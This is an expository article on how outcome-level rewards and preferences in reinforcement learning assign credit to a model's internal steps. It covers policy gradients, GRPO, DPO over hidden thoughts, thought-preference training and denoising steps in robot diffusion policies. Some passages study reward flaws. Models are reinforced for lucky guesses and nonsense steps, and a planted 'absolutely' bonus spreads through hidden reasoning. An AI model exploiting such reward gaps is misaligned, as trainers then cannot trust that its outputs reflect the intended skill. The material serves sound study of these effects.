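# How outcome-level preference signals shape a model's internal multi-step computation

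## What is being trained, and what does the trainer see?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by letting it act, scoring the results, and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a game, an automatic check of an answer, or a person who picks the better of two attempts. Many of the systems that engineers now train this way take anywhere from ten to tens of thousands of small computational steps before they act, and the score usually covers only the final output.

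An internal step is one that does not itself change anything outside the model, while an environment action changes something outside the model or is sent to the user as output. A trajectory is one complete run, including all internal steps and environment actions from start to final result.

### Three systems that compute before they act

A language agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code runner. Given a bug report, it writes some reasoning (its chain of thought), issues a command to run the tests, receives the output, and writes more reasoning. Each token of the reasoning, a word or piece of a word, is an internal step, and the command is an environment action. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a grade-school maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from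 the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also reports that agents in one software-engineering set-up averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. However long the attempt, there is typically a single reward at the end, based on whether it succeeded.

A diffusion policy controls a robot by generating a short sequence of movements from random noise. A neural network removes the noise a little at a time, and each removal is called a denoising step. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. On real robots, it used 100 denoising steps in training and 10 when running, and the 10 steps took about a tenth of a second. In one task, an arm has to push a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. The starting noise helps determine which way the arm goes, but the arm carries out only the sequence that remains after the last step.

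The third system, a recurrent network, gives the trainer the least to observe. It carries activations, the numbers its units compute, from one pass to the next. Its designers can show it a box-pushing puzzle and let it run several passes over the same picture before it has to output a move. Those passes are internal steps too, but they only change the activations and produce no text or partial movement. Language models can do something similar with latent chain of thought, where the model feeds hidden vectors back into itself instead of written words.

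### The vocabulary

One set of terms covers all three. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates most of them with a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F. It receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree with it off, each step's reward depends on the temperature after that step, and a run lasts three steps.

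The *state* is the situation in which the system makes its next choice, say a room at 67°F. The *policy* is the rule, often a partly random one, that turns a state into a choice: "heater on below 70", for instance. Following that rule from 67°F gives the *trajectory* 67, on, 68, on, 69, on, 70. The *reward* is the score for a single step, and each of these three steps earns 1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, so 3 from the start. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later:

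$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9 the same run returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

The last two terms need a policy with some randomness. Suppose the thermostat's first step is "on" or "off" with equal probability and it follows the rule afterwards, with no discount. If the first step is "on", the return is 3. If it is "off", the room goes 66, 67, 68 and the return is 1. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state, which is 2 at 67°F. The *advantage* of a step is the average return after choosing it minus the value of the state, which is +1 for "on" and −1 for "off". Training raises the probability of steps with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, so its success depends largely on how well the trainer can estimate each step's advantage.

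For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. Zhang also describes a coarser view for agents, in which a whole turn counts as one action. Lambert explains that training on human preferences is commonly coarser still, treating the entire response as a single action and setting the discount factor γ to 1.

For the robot, *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) puts one decision process inside another. The inner state is the robot's situation together with the partly denoised movement, and the inner choice is the next, slightly cleaner version. Every denoising step except the last gets zero reward, and the last gets whatever reward the environment gives for the finished movement. *DIA* (2026), a later training method for such policies, assigns rewards in the same way. The drawback, according to the overview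 *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a very long horizon. A task of fifty movements with ten denoising steps each has 500 internal steps, of which 450 get no reward by construction. If the environment gives a reward only when the task is completed, 499 get none.

### From a preference to a training signal

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* when they wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, so they learned the reward from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of this was enough for the backflip. Earlier researchers had also learned from human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks. Today's preference training of language models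 descends from the 2017 method.

The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Give each trajectory τ a score R(τ). The probability that a judge prefers the first to the second is then

$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau^1)}}{e^{R(\tau^1)} + e^{R(\tau^2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2)\big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. A reward model is a network that produces such scores. Its training adjusts the scores until they make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy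 to score highly.

In the 2017 version, the reward model outputs a number for every step, and R is the sum of those numbers over the clip. The formula uses only the sum, so step rewards of 2, 0, 0 explain a preference exactly as well as 0, 0, 2. Comparisons among many different clips narrow down the possibilities, because the same situations appear in different combinations, but no single comparison shows which step was good. Longer runs make the problem worse, and *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) applies the same formula to whole trajectories, using only the total return. The usual reward model for language has no per-step numbers. Lambert describes it as a language model with one extra layer, which takes a prompt and a complete response and gives a single score at the last token.

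Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual objective: high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, with a constant β that sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy π takes the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives

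$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term Z(x) is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write s(y) for the first term on the right, which is β times the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes y than the reference model does. With y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

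$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. The preference judgement still applies to the response as a whole.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is common where a program can check the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, describes sampling a group of responses to the same question (64 in its own experiments) and scoring each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response. If two of four responses are right, every token gets +1 in the right ones and −1 in the wrong ones. The group average serves as an estimate of the expected score on the question, so there is no need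 to train a second large network to estimate it.

### One solution, two records

A jar holds 64 marbles, and 16 are red. What percentage are red? The table shows a solution that reaches the right answer for a bad reason. The middle column shows feedback on the result, and the last column shows feedback on the steps.

| Written step | Outcome reward | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The red fraction is 16/64. | 0 | +1 |
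| 2. Cancel the 6 on top and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. | 0 | −1 |
| 3. 1/4 is 0.25. | 0 | +1 |
| 4. So 25% of the marbles are red. | 1 | +1 |

The second step is nonsense. The same rule would turn 26/63 into 2/3.

Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the result of the whole trajectory. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assigns a reward of 1 to the last token if the answer is correct and 0 to every other token. The trainer therefore records the solution with the cancelled sixes the same way as a flawless one. Some trainers use an outcome reward model, which predicts at every token whether the answer will turn out right. This doesn't solve the problem here because, as Lambert describes it, the model's training copies the final label onto every token, so the cancelled sixes are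 also labelled 1.

Process supervision is feedback on individual steps. A process reward model learns from labels like those in the last column, typically −1 for a wrong step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a correct one. A step's label can depend on what the labeller checks. A labeller who checked only whether 16/64 equals 1/4 would pass step 2, because the two fractions are equal.

Correct step labels can also lead to incorrect credit. In the process-supervised variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised step scores from that point to the end. If those scores equalled the labels above, the tokens of step 2 would receive −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, the same as the sound final step, so the update would encourage step 2 even though it was labelled as an error.

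Outcome supervision needs only an answer key, while Xi and colleagues point out that step labels require skilled annotators, whose preferences may leak into the reward model. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, describes how outcome rewards leave room for memorised patterns and surface cues, while step rewards can produce needlessly long chains of reasoning. It is disputed whether a learner needs step labels at all.

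### Three things called "process"

The labels in the table apply to sentences, which are one meaning of "process" that people easily confuse with two others. In the earlier bug-report example, the agent writes that the failure looks like a date-format problem, opens the parser, edits a line and runs the tests. The written trace is the sentence about dates. The environment actions are open, edit and test, in that order. The computation in the activations is whatever the network did internally to produce both.

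The same three commands could follow a different explanation, or none, and a plausible explanation could accompany an edit that the network arrived at in some other way. Zhang similarly argues that the same text can accompany different hidden states inside the model, and that records of text, actions and rewards alone may not be enough to determine whether a given step helped or hurt.

The three kinds of process are not supervised equally. Step labels on a maths solution apply to the written trace, and the contractors who compared robot clips judged sequences of movements. Nobody in either case labelled activations, and it is hard to see how anyone would mark the fourth of ten denoising steps as right or wrong. Results for one kind of process also may not carry over to another. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports experiments on maths word problems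 in which models reasoned in hidden vectors under outcome supervision alone. These models did not materially outperform models that simply gave an answer, while models that reasoned in writing did much better. This was true of both GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but both are small, and the finding may not hold for large models.

The trainer usually sees only the outcome, but the update changes all the steps that led to it. Some of the steps nobody judged will become more likely because they helped, while others, like the cancelled sixes, may become more likely only because they were present when the answer was right. It is also unclear how long the intermediate computation will grow under this kind of training, and whether a reader could still learn from it how the model got its result.

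## How does one verdict on a whole trajectory become a change to every step?

A trainer with only a final score usually raises or lowers the probability of every step in the trajectory by an amount proportional to that score. This is crude for any single trajectory, because good and bad steps get the same credit, but averaged over many trajectories, the update provably credits each step with its own advantage.

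### The policy gradient

Count internal steps and environment actions alike as steps $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Write $h_t$ for the state before step $t$, which for a language model is the prompt plus all the text so far, and $R$ for the single score at the end. A trajectory τ then has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, π for the model's probability of choosing the step, and P for whatever the environment does next. The trainer wants to increase the average score, J(θ). The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, and because a logarithm turns a product into a sum,

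$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. Each remaining term is the change to the parameters that would make step $a_t$ more likely, and the same R multiplies all of them. This estimator has been known since 1992 as REINFORCE. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to language models, where the sum runs over the tokens of a response.

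The same R on every step does not mean the same average push on every step. At any step, the probabilities of all the possible choices add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If a score does not depend on the choice made at a step, the updates it causes at that step cancel on average. Siboni (2026) uses this in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* to show why a step needs no credit for rewards that arrived before it. Dropping those earlier rewards usually reduces the noise in training, but it doesn't help here because the only reward arrives after the last step.

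The identity is still useful. Average R over everything that could follow step $a_t$, and the result is Q(h_t, a_t), the expected score after that choice. Then subtract V(h_t), the expected score before the choice. V does not depend on the choice, so subtracting it leaves the average unchanged:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, A(h_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad A = Q - V.$$

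A is the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the subtraction also reduces the variance of the estimate. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a common objective for language models, which weights a whole response by its final score, gives a gradient of the same form. *DIA* extends the derivation to single denoising steps.

A step that doesn't affect what comes after it therefore gets zero push on average, because Q is the same whichever choice the model makes, so every choice has an advantage of zero. A correct solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 does reinforce that step. But if the model would usually have reached 1/4 another way, the step has almost no advantage on that question, and on a question with 26/63 its advantage is negative. Training on enough varied questions should therefore discourage the bad rule, even if no one labels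 it as wrong.

The advantage depends on the current policy, however. A plan is worth something only if the model's later steps make use of it.

### A plan or filler

Suppose a model writes one thought before it acts, and the thought is a useful plan half the time and filler the other half. The action is right 80% of the time after a plan and 40% of the time after filler, or 60% overall. A right action scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and the trainer subtracts the average, 0.6, from each score.

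A single number, the plan's logit, controls the choice of thought. The function σ from the previous section turns it into a probability, and a logit of 0 gives 0.5. At that point the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 when the model wrote a plan and −0.5 when it wrote filler. There are four possible trajectories:

| Thought | Action | How often | Score minus average | Push on the plan's logit |
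|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Right | 40% | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| Plan | Wrong | 10% | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| Filler | Right | 20% | +0.4 | −0.20 |
| Filler | Wrong | 30% | −0.6 | +0.30 |

The pushes add up to 0.10 when each is weighted by how often it happens. In general, this sum is p(1 − p) times the difference in success rates, or 0.25 × 0.4 here. Three trajectories in ten still push the wrong way, because a plan came before a mistake or filler came before a success.

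Averaging over a batch of eight trajectories reduces this noise. The standard deviation of the batch's average push is about 0.08, so roughly one batch in ten still lowers the probability of planning. If the average score weren't subtracted, the standard deviation would be about 0.13.

Now suppose the action is right 80% of the time after either thought. The expected push is zero, but the noise for a batch of eight is still about 0.07. A useless thought can therefore easily get a push nearly as large as the average push on a useful one, so one batch is poor evidence about whether a thought helps.

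The two cases separate over many batches. If the probabilities stayed as they are, a hundred batches would add up to a push of about 10 on the useful plan, give or take 0.8, and about 0 on the useless plan, give or take 0.7. The useless plan can still drift, because nothing pulls it back to where it started. Whether real models keep reasoning they don't use is a separate empirical question.

### Small samples and lucky guesses

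Real trajectories contain far more than one choice, and all of their steps share whatever luck went into the final reward.

GRPO compares the responses in a group with one another, so a lucky right answer can count for more when few other responses are right. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that with $n^+$ right and $n^-$ wrong responses in a group, each right response gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺). In a group of 16, that is 1 if eight responses are right and √15, or about 3.87, if only one is. GRPO gives that one response the same advantage whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed.

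Blind guessing on a question with four options is right 25% of the time on average. If a model succeeds by reasoning 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, only about 31% of its right answers come from reasoning. Wang and colleagues also find that 56% of the problems in a standard maths training set have short answers that could in principle be guessed. Guessing would rarely work on many of these problems, though, because their answers are whole numbers from −100 to 100, and a random guess in that range is right 0.5% of the time.

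It is less clear how much harm this does. If all sixteen responses guessed and one was right, its large positive weight and the fifteen small negative ones add up to zero, so the pushes on the decision to guess largely cancel. Harm is more likely when one response guessed correctly and the other fifteen reasoned their way to wrong answers. But if the model's reasoning nearly always fails on such questions, guessing does score better on average, and the update correctly follows the reward. The problem is then that the reward doesn't capture what the trainer wanted, and more samples won't fix that.

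Wang and colleagues propose giving every right response the same weight, however rare it is. With this change, a half-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% over eight maths benchmarks, against 34.2% with GRPO. But it did worse on MATH-500, one of the open-answer tests (53.6% against 56.6%), and DAPO, another GRPO variant, averaged 36.3% without the change, so the evidence for their diagnosis is modest.

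### Every step shares the same weights

In the plan-or-filler example, one number controlled one choice. In a neural network, the same weights produce every token, so an update that makes one step more likely also changes the probabilities of other steps. A step can therefore become more or less common even if its own term averages zero.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found something close to this in the Qwen3 models. These models have a thinking mode, where they write long reasoning before answering, and a no-thinking mode, where the prompt already contains an empty reasoning block. The researchers ran GRPO only in no-thinking mode and rewarded only correct final answers.

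The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Its activations moved 56% of the way from no-thinking to thinking mode along the direction that separates the two. When the researchers reset just eight dimensions of the activations in each layer to the original model's values, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Resetting eight other dimensions, those in which the activations varied most, removed 22% of the gain.

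Part of this shift comes from ordinary credit assignment. Among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones did, so such text had a positive advantage. A single gradient step moved the activations 0.75% of the way to thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among responses to the same question, the step moved the activations slightly away from thinking mode.

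Direct credit does not easily explain another result, from Zhu and colleagues, who scaled up the change that training had made to the weights. At one and a half times the original change, 6% of responses contained the marker that closes a reasoning block, and at three times, 51% did. The reward did not depend on this marker, and the original model had not written it once in 1,260 no-thinking responses. Training therefore had almost nothing to reinforce, and the marker was probably a side effect of other changes to the shared weights. The scaled-up models are far from anything training produced, so the result is better evidence about the direction of the change than about the trained model's normal behaviour.

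### Data from an older policy

The derivation also assumes that the trajectories come from the policy that the trainer is updating. In practice, trainers often split a large batch into parts and update the policy on each part in turn, so the later parts come from an older version of the policy. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can also give the same token slightly different probabilities.

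The exact correction weights each trajectory by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That ratio is a product over tokens, so small changes compound quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the trajectory's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000.

Common methods therefore correct each token by its own ratio only. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that this is a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the ratios with 1 plus the sum of their small deviations from 1. For the 1,000 tokens above, that gives 11 instead of 21,000, so the approximation is accurate only when the two policies are very close. It also credits each step with the advantage it had when the old policy continued from there. If the model has since learned to make better use of its plans, the update undervalues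 them.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a 30-billion-parameter model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With fresh data, the basic policy gradient with the per-token correction was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training stayed stable only when they also fixed which parts of the network handled each token and used clipping, which blocks further updates to a token once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion.

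Clipping can change a policy even when every token's average advantage is zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied training in which a coin flip decides each reward. Because the reward does not depend on the response, every token's average advantage is zero, and a first-order analysis predicts that, without clipping, the variety of the model's outputs will not change. With clipping, they found that the outputs became more predictable. Accuracy also improved in several model families, but they do not attribute this to clipping, and other researchers have found no consistent gain from random rewards.

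### The DPO gradient includes hidden tokens

DPO computes no explicit advantage, but it too changes every token. Suppose each output consists of a hidden thought z and a visible response y, and the judge compares only the responses. The model's probability for the whole output is the product of its probabilities for all the tokens in both parts. Putting this into the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives an update for one pair of

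$$-\nabla L = \beta c\,\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(z^w_t \mid \cdot) + \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y^w_t \mid \cdot) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(z^l_t \mid \cdot) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y^l_t \mid \cdot)\Big].$$

w marks the preferred output, l the rejected one, and the dot stands for everything before the token. The factor c is σ(s_l − s_w), where s is the score from the previous section, now calculated over thought and response together. It starts at 0.5, when the model is identical to the reference model, and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

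The same coefficient, βc, therefore applies to every token in the pair, with a positive sign for the preferred output and a negative sign for the rejected one. Hidden tokens get the same weight as visible ones. If both outputs begin with the same tokens, the contributions of those tokens to the update cancel exactly, so DPO cannot reinforce a choice made in that shared opening.

To compare this with the policy gradient in the plan-or-filler example, we draw two trajectories at random and prefer the one with the right action, splitting ties evenly. Half of the pairs contain one plan and one filler. In those pairs, the trajectory with the plan wins outright 48% of the time and ties 44% of the time, so it is preferred 70% of the time overall. The expected first update to the plan's logit is β × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.10β, where the two factors of 0.5 are c and the share of mixed pairs.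 This is the policy gradient's 0.10 scaled by β. If both thoughts led to the right action 80% of the time, each would be preferred in half of the mixed pairs and the expected update would be zero.

### Thought Preference Optimization

In 2024 most work on written reasoning concerned maths and logic, where a program can check the answer. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) tried to train a model to think before answering ordinary requests, using only judgements of its responses. The method, Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which normally responds directly.

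The researchers prompted the model to write a thought and then a response. A generic prompt left the content of the thought open, while a specific one asked for a draft and an evaluation of it. For each of 5,000 instructions, they sampled eight outputs and gave only the responses to a judge model. They then paired the outputs with the best and worst responses, including the thoughts, for DPO. They repeated this for up to four iterations, with new instructions each time.

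With the specific prompt, the untrained model's thoughts averaged 2,193 characters and its responses 1,300. So at the start of training, the thoughts, which the judge never received, made up well over half of the text that DPO was adjusting.

The comparison model had the same starting point, judge, data and loss, but no thought prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with reference responses.

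| Training iteration | No thoughts | Generic thought prompt | Specific thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 24.9% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 37.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Before the first iteration, asking the model to think made it worse, probably because its earlier training had optimised direct responses. It was still behind the model without thoughts after one iteration, but was ahead from the second on. The best result with thoughts was 52.5%, against 48.4% for the best model without them, though the lead had shrunk to 2.4 points by the fourth iteration.

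On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, the model with the specific prompt scored 37.3%, while the best model without thoughts scored 33.2%. But the result depended on the set-up. With a different judge and a set of synthetic instructions, the model with generic thoughts ended at 24.3%, nine points behind its counterpart without thoughts.

The thoughts also changed in ways nobody had directly asked for. Over four iterations, generic thoughts shrank from 815 to 314 characters and specific ones from 2,125 to 1,494. Some models began to draft and evaluate in several rounds, and occasionally kept doing this without ever giving an answer.

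The clearest failure was in maths. The researchers gave the models grade-school word problems and asked them to respond with only the number, so any working had to go in the thought. With the generic prompt, accuracy fell from 57.2% before training to 10.2% after. The trained model could still do the arithmetic when it was allowed to put its working in the response, scoring 78.5%.

Credit assignment is a plausible explanation. Training credits a thought only for its effect on responses to the training instructions, and only 2.2% of these were about maths. Even on those, the response could include the working, so there was little benefit to calculating in the thought. The thoughts cannot account for the whole problem, though, because the model without thoughts also got worse at giving only the number, falling from 69.7% to 51.3% in a similar set-up.

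### What followed

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, kept the central idea of scoring only the response. Their method, RLMT, first adds a short imitation stage, in which the model learns from about 6,000 examples with thoughts written by Google's Gemini. It then usually trains the model with GRPO on fresh samples instead of with DPO on pairs collected in advance.

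On three chat benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.4 points with RLMT and 27.0 with TPO when training started from the imitation stage. Starting from the raw base model, the averages were 15.6 and −4.6 (one benchmark allows negative scores). RLMT with DPO in place of GRPO averaged only 21.7 from the imitation stage. This fits the argument about old data, because the DPO pairs all came from the initial model, but DPO and GRPO also differ in other ways.

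For every model trained with thoughts, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a matching model without them. Thinking raised the chat average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35.8 to 44.0. The gain was smaller for the base version with the imitation stage, which rose from 32.1 to 35.4. Thinking made little difference on a set of hard maths problems, perhaps because the reward model had learned mostly from chat.

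Bhaskar and colleagues also tested their decision to hide the thoughts from the reward model. When it scored the thought together with the response, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. They think the reward model is poorly suited to judging thoughts. A judge built for that purpose might do better, so the result doesn't rule out scoring thoughts.

Thoughts grew longer during training in RLMT and shorter in TPO. Both methods judged only the response, so this kind of supervision does not by itself determine how long a model thinks. The two methods used different starting models and training algorithms, and TPO penalized longer responses. Any of these differences could be the reason.

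Mistakes in the reward reach the hidden text the same way useful credit does. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's responses contained it, compared with 19% for the model without thoughts, which caught up by step 100.

Other researchers have applied the idea to models that judge responses. *J1* (2025) trains a judge model to write out its thinking and choose the better of two responses. Training with GRPO rewards verdicts that are correct and stay the same when the two responses swap places, and this also changes the thinking the model writes. Like TPO, *Think-J* (2025) starts from the problem that preference datasets record which response won but contain no thinking. One of its two methods trains an extra critic model to help build pairs for DPO, and the other uses reinforcement learning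 with a rule-based reward.

A newer question is whether preferences can teach a model when to think. *Ada-RS* (2026) applied DPO with simply constructed pairs to Qwen3-8B, which thinks before every answer by default, and the model still thought every time. If most of the pairs contained thinking on both sides, the DPO gradient would explain this, because the decision to start thinking would appear in both the preferred and rejected outputs and its contributions would cancel. *Ada-RS* then selected training samples using a reward that accounts for efficiency, and the model thought far less often while keeping its accuracy.

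## How is credit shared between internal steps and the actions they lead to?

For both robots and language agents, training has to assign credit for the result first to the actions taken in the environment and then to the internal steps behind each action. Diffusion policies are the clearest example, because the environment receives only the finished movement and the trainer can calculate the probability of every denoising step.

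### One long chain of decisions

Suppose a robot is in situation s. It draws random noise x₀, refines it K times, and carries out the result, x_K, as its movement a. The environment then changes and the robot starts again from fresh noise. Ren and colleagues' Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO) treats all of these steps as one long decision process in which only the step that completes a movement can earn a reward.

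This flattening makes the policy gradient practical to use. The gradient requires the probability of each choice, but the probability of a finished movement is too hard to compute because a vast number of different chains could end in the same movement. The probability of a single denoising step is much easier to compute, because the step is a random draw from a bell curve with a centre that the network predicts and a width that a schedule sets in advance.

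Flattening also multiplies the number of decisions by K, and earlier researchers had conjectured that policy gradients would work badly on such long chains. Ren and colleagues found that they work well when the policy has already learned from demonstrations. They could often train only the last few denoising steps and use a frozen copy of the original network for the early ones, which saved time and memory without hurting final performance.

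DPPO does not try to work out which denoising step mattered. Its value network takes in only the robot's situation, because training was less stable when the network also had to value the denoised movement. If the steps of one movement run from k = 0 to K − 1, each gets the advantage

$$\hat A_k = w^{K-1-k}\,\big(G - V(s)\big),$$

where G is the return from this movement onward and w is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With w = 0.9 and ten steps, the first step gets 39% as much credit as the last. The weight depends only on the step's position, so a step that settled the robot's route gets the same credit as one in the same position that changed nothing.

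### The value of a half-formed movement

*DIA*, short for denoising intermediate advantage, adds a value for movements that are still partly noise. This is the return the robot can expect if it finishes denoising from there:

$$V_k(s, x_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) \mid s, x_k\big], \qquad A_k = V_{k+1}(s, x_{k+1}) - V_k(s, x_k).$$

Q(s, a) is the expected return after the finished movement a. The advantage of a denoising step is the value after the step minus the value before it.

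Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left for a return of 10 or on the right for a return of 4, and it forms the movement in three denoising steps.

| Point in the chain | Chance of passing left | Value | Shared credit | Stepwise credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 50% | 7.0 | | |
| After step 1 | 80% | 8.8 | +3 | +1.8 |
| After step 2 | 50% | 7.0 | +3 | −1.8 |
| After step 3 | 100% | 10.0 | +3 | +3.0 |

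Shared credit, which is DPPO's rule without the weighting by depth, gives each of the three steps 10 − 7 = +3. Stepwise credit penalises step 2 for lowering the value. The stepwise credits add up to +3 because the intermediate values cancel.

Shared credit pushes step 2 in the wrong direction on this one trajectory, but not on average. For any step k, the shared credit splits into three parts:

$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = \big[V_k - V(s)\big] + A_k + \big[A_{k+1} + \dots + A_{K-1}\big].$$

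For step 2, the three parts are +1.8, −1.8 and +3.0. The first was settled before the step, so by the identity in the previous section it has no effect on average. The last averages zero whatever the step did, because the value after the step already accounts for all the ways the chain might finish. On average, therefore, only the second part, the step's own advantage, has an effect.

With exact values, shared and stepwise credit have the same expected gradient, so any benefit of stepwise credit must come from lower variance. *DIA* reports returns and success rates but not gradient variance, so only the proof supports this explanation. The comparison with DPPO also doesn't fully isolate the effect of variance, because the values come from trained networks, which can be wrong, and DPPO's weighting by depth shrinks the expected contribution of early steps, so its expected gradient differs slightly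 from the true gradient.

In practice, the method averages Q estimates from several networks. Another network learns to predict that average from the partly formed movement. The trainer then adds half the stepwise credit to the ordinary shared credit. If both credit estimates were exact, this would make the expected update larger without changing its direction.

One experiment tested whether the network responds to a half-formed movement. In a simulated task, an arm has to cross a field of obstacles, and the pretrained policy always passed the first obstacle on the right. During training with stepwise credit, the policy switched sides. Six of 50 runs passed on the left after six updates, 24 after seven and all 50 after nine. The researchers took the policy from the seventh update and ran 400 chains from one shared starting point. The network gave all the chains the same value at first, but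 then gave higher values to those heading left, with a gap of 0.32 after two steps and 0.99 after ten.

However, the estimates were rough. The value of a finished movement should equal Q, but the networks that estimate Q produced a gap of only 0.36 between left and right. The policy still switched to the left-hand route, while DPPO kept to the original one.

### Results and controls

The table compares the two methods on simulated tasks, with success rates in brackets. Lift, Square and Transport come from the Robomimic benchmark, and the other two tasks involve assembling furniture.

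| Task | DPPO return | DIA return |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 265.9 (100%) | 273.6 (100%) |
| Square | 287.2 (98%) | 302.3 (98%) |
| Transport | 356.1 (90%) | 438.5 (91%) |
| One-leg | 203.2 (79%) | 227.1 (82%) |
| Lamp | 447.0 (35%) | 538.4 (47%) |

On Transport, a long task for two arms, the return rose 23% with almost no change in the success rate. The robot earns reward at every step once the task is complete, so finishing sooner raises the return, and the median time to completion fell by 21%. On Lamp, the robot also succeeded more often.

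The two methods differed most on a kitchen task with four subtasks, where no demonstration included all four. The policy with stepwise credit completed all four in 69% of runs, while DPPO never did. When every demonstration showed the full sequence, the methods did about equally well. This fits the idea that finer credit matters most when the policy has to find new behavior. The study included no tests on physical robots.

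Several controls on Transport help explain the gain. The figures are rewards during training, so they are lower than the final returns above.

| Credit for denoising steps | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Full stepwise method | 375 |
| Half-formed movements valued from sampled returns instead of Q | 332 |
| DPPO | 318 |
| Random numbers in place of value changes | 299 |
| One value function for the whole flattened chain | 235 |

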